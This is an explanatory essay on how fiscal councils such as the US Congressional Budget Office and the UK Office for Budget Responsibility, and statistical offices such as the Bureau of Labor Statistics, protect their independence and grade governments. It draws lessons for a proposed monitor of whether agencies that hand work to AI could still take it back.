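# Fiscal councils and statistical offices as models for an independent monitor of AI reversibility

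## What are fiscal councils and statistical offices, and why take them as models?

Governments publish many of the figures used to judge them, such as inflation, employment, public debt and the debt they expect to have in five years. A minister facing an election gains from a low inflation figure or an optimistic forecast of tax revenue. Voters and lenders cannot easily check either one, because they do not have the tax records or survey returns, and few would have time to work through a budget if they did.

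Many countries therefore pay for public bodies to measure the government and publish the results, even when the government dislikes them. A statistical office collects data and publishes official figures such as inflation, employment and national income. A fiscal council assesses the government's budget plans and forecasts. The term here includes parliamentary budget offices such as the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Both could serve as models for a body that monitors whether people who hand work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) could still take them back. The comparison rests on a shared problem, which economists have studied closely in the case of public debt.

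### Deficit bias

Deficit bias is the tendency of governments to borrow more than they themselves would choose over the long run. The IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026) puts global public debt at just under 94 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, a year's output) in 2025 and projects 100 percent by 2029, but high debt alone does not prove deficit bias. Yared (2019), in *Rising Government Debt*, accepts that a state should borrow through a war or a financial crisis to spread the cost over many years, but finds the long rise in advanced economies' debt since the 1970s much harder to justify. Governments could foresee population ageing, and a government that expects higher pension bills should pay down debt beforehand. Yet across 22 advanced economies, the countries that aged most between 1980 and 2015 tended to add the most debt.

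Yared therefore considers political explanations. Older voters give less weight to the distant future, and their share of the population has grown. Parties that each spend on their own supporters treat the budget as a commons. If N parties will share the later bill equally, each counts only 1/N of the cost of the debt it causes. A party that may lose the next election would rather spend now than leave the money to its rivals.

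Any of these pressures makes a government behave like a person who always plans to start exercising tomorrow. Economists describe this pattern with two discount factors, both below 1. The first, δ, is only a little below 1 and applies to each year of waiting. The second, β, is an extra discount on everything that is not in the present. This year therefore has weight 1, next year βδ, and the year after βδ². If, for illustration, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, consider a savings measure that would cost 1 unit next year and bring back 1.5 units the year after. Today the cost weighs 0.57 and the gain 0.81, so the government sincerely announces the measure. A year later the cost falls in the present and weighs 1, while the gain weighs 0.86, so the government drops the measure even though nothing about it has changed.

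A government's promise of fiscal restraint is worth little because, as Yared puts it, governments want their successors to be frugal but do not want to be frugal themselves. A government can also hide a broken promise by slightly raising its growth forecast, which increases expected tax revenue and makes the same budget appear to fit the plan. If lenders and voters cannot tell whether the promise has been kept, the government gains nothing by keeping it. This is the argument for having an observer outside the government.

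How much that observer can achieve depends on where the bias comes from. *The Functions and Impact of Fiscal Councils* (Debrun, Kinda et al., 2013), a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, lists among the causes "fiscal illusion", the public's failure to fully grasp the limits on what the state can spend. Better information helps directly with that. Yared puts less weight on fiscal illusion, partly because voters under an illusion would have no reason to demand limits on borrowing, yet such limits have spread. In 2015, 92 countries had fiscal rules, meaning lasting limits on deficits, spending or other budget totals, up from seven in 1990. If the bias comes from impatience or from quarrels over shares of the budget, better figures will not remove it, though they can make a broken promise visible and so more damaging to the government that broke it.

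Beetsma and Debrun give a formal version of this argument on the economics site VoxEU. In their model, voters cannot observe how competent a politician is. A council that clarifies the state of the budget helps voters choose competent governments more often. It also pushes every government towards smaller deficits, because each one wants to look competent before the next election. The council needs no power over the budget for this to work, but voters must hear what it publishes and care about it.

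### Who collects, who forecasts, who grades and who acts

Debrun and colleagues sort the remedies for biased policy into rules, delegation and persuasion, and fiscal councils work by persuasion. The usual example of delegation is the independent central bank, which sets interest rates itself. Some academics proposed a similar authority for deficits, which would set the year's borrowing limit and could adjust certain taxes to enforce it. No country had created one when Debrun and colleagues wrote. They consider the idea wrong in principle, because budgets distribute money between people and generations, and elected politicians should make that choice. They also think it unrealistic, because politicians never want to give up that power.

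The IMF defines a fiscal council as a permanent agency with a mandate, in statute or from the executive, to assess the government's fiscal plans and performance publicly and without partisan influence, against official objectives such as sustainable public finances. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 of them at the end of 2024, more than double the number in 2010. They vary widely in institutional location and size. Canada and Italy place theirs in parliament, Finland places its council in the audit office, and Belgium has one attached to the executive. *Principles for independent fiscal institutions and case studies* (von Trapp, Lienert and Wehner, 2016) surveyed 18 countries and reports that the US Congressional Budget Office had 246 staff, while half of the institutions had fewer than 30.

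Statistical offices are often part of the executive they measure. US law defines a statistical agency as any part of the executive branch that mainly gathers, processes or analyses data to produce statistics, as quoted in the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System* (2024) counts 13 principal US agencies of this kind, within a system of more than 100 bodies. Because these agencies sit inside the executive, their independence depends mostly on professional rules. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) call on agencies to choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and to release figures impartially, and entitle them to comment when others misuse the figures.

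People often confuse four jobs that belong to different bodies. The table below separates them, using an invented country with a deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP.

| Job | What it produces | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | "Last year's deficit was 3.4 percent." | Statistical office |
| Forecasting | "On present plans, next year's deficit will be 3.9 percent." | Finance ministry; some fiscal councils |
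| Grading against a standard | "The limit is 3 percent and no exemption applies, so the government is in breach." | Fiscal council |
| Acting on the grade | A tax rise, a spending cut, or a decision to do neither | Government and parliament |

A fiscal council with a spotless reputation will still judge wrongly if its data are wrong or late. Casey's *Independent Fiscal Institutions* lists access to information and stable resources among the key challenges for such bodies. Finance ministries know more than the councils and have more staff. A council also needs a standard to judge against, and for fiscal rules that standard comes from legislators or a treaty. A statistical office publishes a figure without judging whether it meets a standard.

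Some countries have a "comply or explain" rule, under which the government must follow the fiscal council's assessment or say publicly why it does not. Alonso and colleagues find versions of this rule or of formal consultation in Grenada, Spain and the United Kingdom, and warn that a council confined to such a role may have limited effect on the budget. Elected politicians still make the decision under both arrangements.

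### Reversibility and the response trigger

Suppose a public benefits agency employs 400 caseworkers to decide disability claims. It hands the first decision on each claim to an AI system and keeps 100 caseworkers for appeals. Costs fall. Over the next five years, without anyone deciding to make the arrangement permanent, the agency does not replace people who retire, closes its training course and lets the manual go out of date. Then the system turns out to be rejecting a whole group of valid claims. The agency can cancel the contract at 90 days' notice, so the hand-over is formally reversible. But the agency has only 30 people left who have ever decided a claim, and it would need perhaps two years to recruit and train the rest while claimants wait.

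Reversibility in this sense comes in degrees. A reversibility indicator measures how far people could still undo or change an arrangement involving AI, and what that would take. For the benefits agency, it might be the months and money needed to decide claims at the old standard without the system. Like a high debt, a bad value is not necessarily a mistake. Few taxpayers would want to maintain a skill that no longer had any use. The indicator shows what reversing a choice would take while somebody accountable can still make that choice.

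The agency is in much the same position as a finance ministry. The saving in wages appears in this year's accounts, while the consequences of the lost skill fall on whoever runs the agency when something goes wrong. Its managers know better than any outsider how many staff could still do the work, and they have an incentive to report that they could switch back at any time. Unlike debt, however, reversibility has no agreed unit or long accounting practice behind it. A monitor would also need some information from the company that supplies the system, whereas a fiscal council mostly needs data from its own government.

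A response trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a stated action when an indicator crosses a stated threshold. In the example, the agency must stop cutting caseworkers and reopen the training course if bringing the work back would take more than 12 months. Like a fiscal rule, a response trigger is attractive because people bind themselves before they are tempted. But someone has to estimate the number of months. If the agency does so, it can assume that most retired caseworkers would return, count staff who only ever handled complaints, and report 11 months, so the rule never takes effect.

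Fiscal rules have this weakness too. Some countries limit the structural deficit, which is the deficit after removing the effects of booms and slumps, but Alonso and colleagues point out that no method for this adjustment is universally accepted. Whoever chooses the method can therefore influence whether the government complies. Chile and Colombia give the underlying estimates to panels of experts. Costa Rica has instead sought compliance by excluding certain entities or spending from its rules. Yared's account of the theory includes the same difficulty, since a rule can refer to debt or GDP but not to facts that only the government knows. An independent monitor can make some of those facts public so that a rule can use them.

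Accurate reporting does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The US Budget Control Act of 2011 set public spending caps, and Congress raised them in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Switzerland's debt, by contrast, fell from 29 percent of GDP in 2003, when the country adopted a fiscal rule, to 20 percent in 2016. Yared cites both cases. The American case is more typical. Alonso and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of advanced economies did not comply with their debt rules over 2009–2019, although some of those limits become binding only at a later date. Fewer than 40 percent of countries have a mechanism for correcting a breach. A trigger therefore needs someone to act when it is met, as well as a trustworthy monitor to report that it has been met, and the monitor can only do the reporting.

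### Dismissal, defunding and capture

A government that dislikes a figure can change its policy or attack the monitor. Von Trapp and colleagues observe that a fiscal council may serve a country's long-term interest, but politicians are tempted to constrain it in the short term to avoid criticism. Three kinds of attack recur, and they need different defences.

A government can dismiss the head of a fiscal council or statistical office, as President Trump did with the US commissioner of labor statistics in August 2025. Dismissal is a single, public event. The usual defence is removal protection, a legal rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes or by a stated procedure. Almost three-quarters of the institutions that von Trapp and colleagues examined had clearly defined criteria for dismissing their leaders.

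Defunding a monitor leaves its head in post but takes away money or staff. Outsiders find this harder to recognise than dismissal, because a cut meant as punishment can look like an attempt to save money. The monitor still publishes, but less often or without the costly surveys and models that made its figures worth reading. Fixing the budget for several years prevents a government from responding to one year's report by cutting the next year's funding. Some councils still lack financial protection that matches their mandates, according to Alonso and colleagues.

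Capture is the hardest attack to see. A captured monitor keeps its name, its powers and often its budget, and still publishes reports on schedule, but it serves the people it is supposed to monitor. Its head may owe the job to them, or its staff may rely on them for data and for their next post. Legal checklists miss this. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fiscal Council Dataset* that the IMF's database of councils records what the law provides, not how far anyone follows it. Beetsma and Debrun allow that governments may design some councils as "smokescreens" from the start. Protection against one attack can also make another worse, because a long fixed term protects a captured head from dismissal as well as an honest one.

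## How do fiscal councils and the US Congressional Budget Office grade governments?

Fiscal councils do most of their work around the annual budget. They check the forecast behind it, compare the plans with the fiscal rules, publish a verdict and wait for the government to respond. The CBO also has an annual routine, but Congress knows it mainly for its "scores", or estimates of what bills would cost. A score can embarrass a bill's sponsors if it comes out just before a vote, but few European councils have the staff or the timetable to produce one in time.

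### A fiscal council's year

A budget starts with a forecast of growth, employment and prices, and a small error in it can hide part of the deficit. If tax revenue is 40 percent of GDP and rises in step with it, a forecast that overstates GDP by 1 percent makes the deficit look smaller by 0.4 percent of GDP. Euro-area governments must therefore use a forecast that an independent body has produced or endorsed. Of the 31 fiscal councils covered in the European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025), five produce the forecast and 14 endorse it. In Finland and France the council only assesses it, and most councils outside the euro area have had little or no role in the forecast.

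About half of the councils then endorse or assess the government's forecasts of revenue and spending before parliament adopts the budget plans. Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council does so only afterwards, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), so its assessment comes too late to influence the vote.

Councils judge compliance with fiscal rules both before and after the budget year. Before the year starts, a council asks whether the government's plans would meet the rule if the forecast proved right. If they wouldn't, the government still has time to change them. After the year ends, the council checks the actual figures. This second check is a core task, and by 2025 every EU country except Poland had a council with a mandate to do it. The Austrian council reports on compliance in May or June and again in December. It can also recommend that the government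 start, extend or end corrective measures.

Some councils also estimate how much particular policies would cost or save, which is known as costing. If a government promises to save money by restricting a benefit, the costing has to estimate how many people would lose it and how many would claim a different benefit instead. Austria's council occasionally does this with a microsimulation tool, a program that applies tax and benefit rules to data on individual households. Only a handful of councils, including those of Italy and the Netherlands, base their assessments on costings. A council that cannot cost a measure has to rely on the finance ministry's figure.

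Publishing a report does not guarantee that parliament will hear from the council. In 2024 about a third of the councils appeared before their parliaments at least four times, but a quarter were never invited.

The last step is the government's reply, and formal duties are a poor guide to what governments do in practice. Danish and Dutch governments reply to their long-established councils by tradition, without a legal obligation. Austria's government has committed to replying and publishes its statements on the finance ministry's website. Yet the Austrian council told the European Commission that the official reply in 2024 took more than two months and drew no meaningful response in the media. By then the original assessment was presumably no longer news. In most EU countries, governments have had to comply or explain only when a council found that they had broken a fiscal rule.

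Councils also review old forecasts. Austria's council examined forecasts for 2005–2023 by the finance ministry and the country's main economic research institute, and found no systematic bias. When its own budget forecasts miss, it separates errors caused by the economy, revised data and new government measures from the rest. This makes it easier to judge a forecaster fairly, because a government can make a sound forecast wrong by changing its policy the following month.

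### What Directive 2024/1265 requires

Before 2024, EU law required little more than an independent forecast in the euro area and a check on national fiscal rules. Directive 2024/1265 assigns both tasks to fiscal councils in every member state. It also requires them to assess whether their country's budget rules and procedures are consistent, coherent and effective, which few councils had attempted. Member states had until 31 December 2025 to put the directive into national law.

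The directive also sets conditions for the councils' independence. Councils may not take instructions and must be free to speak publicly. Governments must appoint their members transparently, on the basis of relevant expertise, and give the councils adequate, stable resources and timely access to information. Independent evaluators must review the councils regularly.

The comply-or-explain duty now covers a council's assessments in general, as well as breaches of a fiscal rule. The European Commission warns that a legal obligation does not guarantee a meaningful reaction. A minister can refuse and give only a short explanation that nobody reads. The duty helps most where a journalist or an opposition party will compare the explanation with the council's assessment.

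From May 2032, governments will have to involve their fiscal councils in the multi-year budget plans they submit to the EU, provided the councils have built up enough capacity. About half the member states already did so voluntarily in the first round of plans.

Many fiscal councils may be too small to assess governments thoroughly. The European Commission found that the median council had 6.5 staff, of whom four were economists or legal experts, and a budget of around €900,000 in 2024. One of Luxembourg's two councils had €100,000, while Spain's had about €11 million and 67 staff. A council with four specialists can check a ministry's forecast, but it will struggle to produce its own, estimate the cost of the main measures and project pension spending over several decades. The councils that report no work on long-term sustainability are almost all small.

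Extra money would not always solve this. Several councils have money for posts they cannot fill, often because they must use civil-service pay scales that do not attract suitable economists. The law also rarely protects a council's budget. Malta links its council's funding to inflation, Latvia requires enough money for a certain amount of work, and Portugal allows cuts only in exceptional circumstances that the government must justify.

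Many councils also lacked the independence safeguards that the directive now requires. Only about half had a legal ban on taking instructions, and another third had a more general reference to independence. Finance ministries often strongly influence who leads the council that will judge them. Ireland instead advertises the post and has a selection committee draw up a shortlist. In Italy, the budget committees of both houses of parliament shortlist ten people by a two-thirds majority. About three-quarters of councils have a legal right to the information they need, but disputes over budget data still arise. Two-thirds of councils have never had an external evaluation.

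The councils reported most of these figures themselves in a survey, and the Commission counted only laws adopted by mid-October 2025. The figures describe the situation before the directive could have had much effect.

### How the CBO makes a baseline and a cost estimate

Congress created the CBO through the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974. President Nixon had been refusing to spend money Congress had approved, a practice known as impoundment. Congress wanted to take back control of the budget, but it relied on the president's budget office for most of its figures. The CBO opened in 1975 to give Congress a separate source. It serves the two budget committees first, then the other committees that handle spending and tax, and individual members when time allows. It does not recommend policies.

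CBO's staff had grown to 274 by March 2026, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*. In that request, its director, Swagel, asked for $76.3 million, 85 percent of it for pay and benefits.

The CBO measures the cost of a bill against its baseline, a ten-year projection of revenue, spending and debt that assumes current laws generally stay in place. The baseline is a benchmark more than a prediction, since Congress may well change those laws. The February 2026 baseline showed federal debt rising from 101 percent of GDP at the end of fiscal year 2026 to 120 percent in 2036, according to a summary by the American Action Forum, a think tank.

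The CBO's "current law" baseline also has several exceptions, which Congress wrote into the Deficit Control Act of 1985. The CBO must assume that most large programmes and certain taxes continue after they expire. It must also assume that the state pension pays full benefits even after its trust fund runs out, although the law would then limit payments to what the fund receives each year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) gives the size of these exceptions in reply to a congressman who had asked how far the baseline departs from the law. In the January 2025 baseline, continuing the programmes added $1.8 trillion to projected spending over 2026–2035, and the trust fund assumption, which also covers the transport fund, added $1.7 trillion. The continued taxes brought in $0.4 trillion, so the three assumptions together added $3.1 trillion to the deficit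 before interest.

When an agency proposes a regulation, the CBO usually counts half of its expected effect, then the whole effect once the regulation is final. A baseline can still go out of date quickly. The CBO released its February 2026 baseline on 11 February. Less than two weeks later, after a Supreme Court ruling on President Trump's tariffs, Swagel said the office would recalculate tariff revenue, which it had recently estimated at $3 trillion over a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *CBO Plans New Fiscal Estimates After Trump Cements Tariff Plan* (2026).

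A cost estimate projects how a bill would change the budget relative to the baseline. For most tax changes, the CBO uses estimates by the Joint Committee on Taxation, another non-partisan congressional staff. An example of how the CBO estimates the rest is a section of the 2025 tax and spending act that stops certain groups of immigrants from receiving tax credits that help pay for health insurance.

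CBO analysts used government records to estimate how many people belonged to those groups, and adjusted the number for population projections and for policy changes up to 10 April 2025. They then estimated how many would meet the income limits and other conditions, and how many of those would enrol, allowing for evidence that recent immigrants use federal programmes less than similar people born in the United States. They concluded that the section would reduce enrolment through the main insurance marketplaces by an average of 800,000 immigrants a year over 2025–2034, cutting direct spending by $69.8 billion. The published score gives the spending figure to the nearest million dollars, but an error at any of these steps would carry through to it.

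The choice of baseline can matter as much as the modelling. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and expires next year, and a bill extends it with 10 percent more funding. Compared with the law as written, the bill costs $1.1 billion a year. If the baseline assumes that the programme continues, the bill costs $0.1 billion a year. The CBO typically gives both figures for such bills.

An AI monitor would face the same problem. If half of the benefits agency's experienced caseworkers would have retired anyway, the monitor would have to decide whether to attribute the cost of replacing them to the AI system. That decision could double the reported cost of going back, so the monitor would need to make it before anyone knew which answer would help the agency.

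### One bill, several deficits

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed its version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending act. In June the CBO published three estimates of how much that version would add to deficits over 2025–2034.

The conventional estimate was $2.4 trillion. It allows for changes in people's behaviour, such as enrolling in a different programme, but assumes the bill would not change the size of the economy. By long-standing convention, it also leaves out interest on the extra borrowing the bill would require.

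Congress then asked for that interest, known as debt service. The CBO put it at $551 billion, which raised the total to $3.0 trillion.

The third estimate was "dynamic", meaning that it included effects on the whole economy. Lower taxes would encourage some people to work and invest more, and the larger economy would reduce the deficit before interest by $85 billion. But more government borrowing would raise interest rates, adding $441 billion to the interest on debt that was already in the baseline. With these effects included, the estimate was $2.8 trillion.

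| Estimate of the House bill | What it includes | Added deficit, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Taxes and spending, with the size of the economy fixed | $2.4 trillion |
| Conventional with debt service | The above, plus $551 billion of interest on the bill's own borrowing | $3.0 trillion |
| Dynamic | The conventional estimate, minus $85 billion from growth, plus $441 billion from higher interest rates | $2.8 trillion |
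| All effects added together | The dynamic estimate plus the $551 billion | about $3.3 trillion |

The $2.8 trillion leaves out the $551 billion of debt service, so comparing only the second and third figures could give the false impression that economic growth would pay for $0.2 trillion of the bill. Once debt service is included, the economic response makes the bill more expensive, because higher interest rates cost more than growth saves.

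A larger dispute followed in the Senate. Many of the bill's tax cuts extended earlier cuts that were due to expire at the end of 2025. Under the usual baseline, in which those cuts expire, the CBO estimated that the Senate version would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits. Senate Republicans chose a baseline in which the cuts continue, under which the same bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion. The CBO published both results, so anyone could see that the baseline accounted for the difference, but it could not prevent the Senate from using the more convenient baseline.

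### Why a score matters if nobody has to obey it

Congress can pass a bill whatever the CBO estimates, but the estimates matter because Congress uses them in its own budget procedures. The 2025 act went through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. A reconciliation bill must stay within the budget targets Congress has set for it, and it may not raise deficits beyond the years those targets cover. A bad score can therefore force the sponsors to rewrite a bill. Opponents can also cite the score, which comes from an office whose director the sponsors' own party helped to appoint.

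But the budget committees control how Congress uses the estimates, as the dispute over the Senate baseline showed. The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 separately requires automatic spending cuts when new laws add to the deficit. The White House's Office of Management and Budget keeps the tally of what those laws add, generally using its own estimates. Congress can require it to use the CBO's but rarely has. Lawmakers can also clear the tally before any cuts happen. Representative Andrew Clyde complained to the CBO that clearing it was like running up a huge credit-card bill and shredding the statement.

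Timing explains much of the CBO's influence. Swagel told Congress that the office almost always completes a cost estimate before a bill reaches a floor vote, so members usually vote with the estimated cost on record. Earlier, the CBO often gives confidential estimates to the people drafting a bill so that they can change it. Representative Glenn Grothman objected that other committee members may not see these estimates and can be voting without that information. The CBO replied that preliminary estimates are often incomplete or refer to an earlier draft, and that preparing them for publication would take more time and money.

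### Appointing and removing the director

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the CBO's director after hearing recommendations from the House and Senate budget committees. The law requires them to ignore party and consider only fitness for the job. The four-year term ends on 3 January of the year before a presidential election, but a director may stay on until a successor takes over.

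Removing the director is much easier than appointing one. *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office*, from The Lobby News, points out that either chamber can dismiss the director by resolution. The law does not require that chamber to prove any grounds or get the other chamber's agreement. The president has no role in removal, which protects the director from the White House but not from an angry majority in one chamber.

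Phillip Swagel's tenure as CBO director shows that the arrangement can still produce continuity. He took office in June 2019 to complete an existing term. He stayed on after it ended in January 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Phillip Swagel*. ExecutiveGov's *Congress Extends Phillip Swagel’s Term as Budget Office Director* reports that later that year a Republican Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, and a Democratic president pro tempore, Patty Murray, reappointed him until 3 January 2027.

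### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

During the debate over the 2025 act, the White House dismissed the CBO as biased and inaccurate. In November 2025 the House Budget Committee held an oversight hearing on the office, and eight members, all Republicans, then submitted written questions. Many of these questions concerned real weaknesses.

Clyde asked about the accuracy of a 2022 estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The CBO had expected extra funding for tax enforcement to bring in $7.1 billion by the end of September 2024, but the tax agency had announced only $1.3 billion. The CBO answered that the smaller figure covered a few specific initiatives and that the agency had not tracked everything the money produced. It had also lowered its forecast in February 2024, partly because the agency was slow to hire and train auditors. Without better data from the tax agency, nobody can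 tell how accurate the original estimate was.

Several members wanted the CBO to release the code for all of its models so that outsiders could repeat its work. The CBO has published 24 collections of code and data online, and users can reproduce published results with some of them. The office argued that it cannot publish the rest in full because many models use confidential tax, health or business records, and a user might be able to infer the restricted data from the results. Preparing code for outside users also takes time that analysts would otherwise spend analyzing bills. These are good reasons, but they mean the public has to trust some important estimates without being able to reproduce them.

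Representative Lloyd Smucker asked why the CBO's scores do not include a measure of confidence. The CBO has published ranges for the deficit and the economy, based on its past errors, that have a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome. It generally does not do this for individual bills because the work would delay the estimate and there is rarely enough data. That is reasonable for a small bill, but for one that may add more than $2 trillion to the debt, even a rough range would give Congress more information than a single number.

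Some complaints were about choices that belong to Congress. Grothman asked whether anything prevented the CBO from including interest in its cost estimates. The office replied that this would often need little extra work, but that the budget committees would have to order the change for estimates used in enforcing the budget. House Budget Committee chair Jodey Arrington backed a bill for more frequent baselines, and Legis1 quotes him as warning that without timely data "we're flying blind". Yet the CBO already receives more requests than its staff can handle. It conceded that its projections of new drug development leave out new uses discovered after a drug's approval, because it has lacked the resources to include them.

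Congress has also weakened the office by leaving a gap in the law. For years the CBO used income data from the Department of Education to estimate the cost of student grants and loans. In 2024 the department began receiving some of those data directly from the tax agency, which made them protected tax records that the CBO has no right to see. Swagel warned in 2026 that this would significantly reduce the CBO's ability to analyse the programmes, and he asked Congress to amend the tax code. Nobody appears to have intended the change as a punishment, but it shows how easily a monitor can lose a source when another agency changes its procedures.

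The attempt to remove Swagel addressed none of this. On 15 January 2026 Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, introduced House Resolution 1006. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) is a single sentence that would remove the director immediately and gives no reason. The same day, another member introduced a bill that GovInfo's *Congressional Budget Office*, an index to congressional proceedings, lists under "China Budget Office: redesignate". The resolution went to the budget committee, and BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, showed no further action by June. A bare majority of one chamber could end a director's tenure, and even a failed resolution can remind him of that.

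In November 2026, Swagel announced that he would instead retire at the end of his term in January, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter on congressional spending from the law firm Steptoe. The incoming chairs of the budget committees, Senator Tim Kaine and Representative Brendan Boyle, will vet candidates and recommend a successor. Both are Democrats, and their party will also hold the two offices that make the appointment. The law requires the appointing officials to disregard party, but they will not need any Republican's agreement.

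### The UK Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain's fiscal council has a more central role in the budget. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), founded in 2010, produces the official forecasts of the economy and the public finances, which the Chancellor (the finance minister) uses to plan the budget. It also scrutinises the government's costings of new measures and judges whether the government is more likely than not to meet its own fiscal targets. The OBR is not allowed to examine alternative policies, so opposition parties cannot ask it to cost their proposals. The CBO, by contrast, works for Congress and handles requests from both parties.

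The chair also has stronger protection than the CBO's director. The Chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair.

Governments can still try to avoid the OBR. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, and investors sold British government debt heavily. Parliament responded in 2024 with a law requiring the Treasury to request an OBR assessment before announcing major tax or spending measures. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must produce one anyway.

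These safeguards protect the OBR from ministers, but they did not prevent its own mistake in November 2025, when its assessment of the budget became available on its website before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had begun her speech. Journalists and financial traders learned the main measures from it. The OBR's investigation found that people had opened the document early by guessing its web address. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December. The forecast was not at issue, but ministers had shown the OBR their plans in confidence, and they have less reason to share information early with a body that cannot keep it secure.

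The CBO also had a security failure that autumn, when intruders gained access to some of its emails. It expected to spend more than $7.1 million on cybersecurity in 2026. Swagel told Congress that the extra cybersecurity expense and higher payroll costs meant cutting staff from 274 to about 268.

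## How do statistical offices keep politicians away from the numbers?

The OBR lost its chair because one document came out early. Statistical offices must keep equally sensitive figures secret every month and stop people with a stake in them from changing them. They do this by dividing the work among many staff, fixing the publication date in advance and telling powerful people the result as late as possible. The US payroll figure, which estimates how many jobs employers added or cut in a month, shows how these protections work together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), an agency inside the Department of Labor, publishes it in the monthly jobs report, usually at 8:30 a.m. on the first Friday of the month.

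### From an employer's payroll to the jobs report

Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. Federal law doesn't require them to answer. *Current Employment Statistics*, part of the BLS handbook, explains how staff check the replies. Software compares each reply with the same employer's earlier ones. It rejects impossible answers, such as more women than total employees, and flags unlikely ones, such as average pay above 25 times the minimum wage. An analyst then decides whether to accept a flagged reply, query it or leave it out.

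The tests use no data from other employers and no estimate of the total, so a reply cannot fail because it makes the national figure look bad. Erica Groshen, who ran the BLS from 2013 to 2017, said in Marketplace's *Why suspending the monthly jobs report is a terrible idea* (2025) that staff look for anything odd in a company's own pattern, "not whether the total is unwelcome to the White House". Analysts have some discretion to adjust the thresholds if the tests reject too many good replies. The BLS keeps those thresholds secret to protect employers' data, so outsiders cannot check this step directly.

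The BLS then calculates how employment changed at employers that replied in both months. Suppose the replies from one industry, weighted to represent all its employers, show 100,000 jobs last month and 100,200 this month. That 0.2 percent growth means 10,000 extra jobs in an industry of 5 million. The survey takes time to pick up new firms, and closed firms look much like firms that failed to reply, so the BLS adds an allowance for openings and closures, modeled on past patterns.

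Finally, statisticians remove regular seasonal swings, such as school staff leaving payrolls in summer. This adjustment can be far larger than the change that remains. In July 2025, the number of jobs fell by more than 1 million before adjustment but rose by 73,000 after it (St. Louis Fed, 2025).

| Stage | Who can see the data | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's reply | The employer and BLS collection staff | One employer's answer |
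| Screening | BLS analysts | Whether an unusual reply counts |
| Estimation and seasonal adjustment | BLS career statisticians | The total, if they depart from set methods and colleagues keep quiet |
| Final figures, usually by Wednesday | The commissioner, who heads the BLS | The accompanying text |
| Thursday afternoon | White House economic officials and the president | Nothing in the report, though they could leak it |
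| Friday, 8:30 | Everyone | Nothing |

The commissioner is the only presidential appointee at the BLS, according to Straight Arrow News, and takes no part in collecting or processing the data. Groshen told Connecticut Public (2025) that commissioners see only final numbers and mostly approve the narrative accompanying the tables. A commissioner who wanted to change a total would need help from the staff who compiled it, and any of them could tell a journalist.

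Protecting the numbers from politicians depends on staff who can refuse political demands without losing their jobs. Treasury & Risk's *Changes Don't Come Easy to the BLS* (2025) warns that an executive order on policymaking employees could remove career statisticians' civil service protections if the administration applied it to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A commissioner also has more influence over next year's methods than over this month's figure.

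### Release calendars and early access

In 1971 the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for the way it described newly released unemployment figures. Congress began monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the president's budget office issued a rule for all major economic figures, known as Directive No. 3, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive 4*. The main provisions still in use date from the office's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985).

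Under the directive, an agency must announce the date and time of every release for the coming year. It can change a date only in special, unforeseen circumstances, and must explain why. This prevents a government from holding back a bad figure until after an election. The agency should publish within 22 working days after the period it measured ends, which leaves less time for leaks. If it plans to change the method behind a monthly figure, it must announce the change at least three reports ahead, before anyone can know whether the new method will make the government look better.

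A statistical office can keep to its release calendar only if its staff are at work. The US federal government shut down on 1 October 2025 because Congress had not approved its funding, and the September jobs report did not come out until 20 November. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, records that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published only partial data for October.

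The directive gives the president the figures early, through the chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Anyone who receives them under embargo gets them at most 30 minutes before release. After release, officials outside the statistical agency must wait 30 minutes before commenting, so that the public sees the figures before the government's interpretation. The wait was an hour until the Office of Management and Budget (2024) shortened it.

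On Thursday 8 January 2026, President Trump posted a chart that included job figures due for release the next morning. According to Newsday (2026), White House officials sign confidentiality agreements when they receive the report, but they also write a summary for the president, and the chart came from that summary. "When people give me things, I post them," Trump said. The Spokesman-Review reported that a White House official called the disclosure inadvertent. Groshen said the law allows fines and jail for early disclosure, though earlier offenders had mostly received light penalties.

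Early access let the president present the figures first, though not change them, and gave anyone who understood the chart a chance to trade before the market had the full report. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) avoids this risk more simply. In 2017 it stopped giving ministers early access to its own statistics, so they now have to respond with less preparation.

### Why the first estimate changes

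Most revisions happen because employers reply late. The BLS publishes its first estimate after 10 to 16 days of collecting data, then updates it in each of the next two months. In 2024, about 60 percent of participating employers replied in time for the first estimate, 89 percent for the second and 91 percent for the third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025). If employment grew more slowly at the firms that replied late, the estimate falls. The BLS also uses the extra replies to recalculate the seasonal adjustment.

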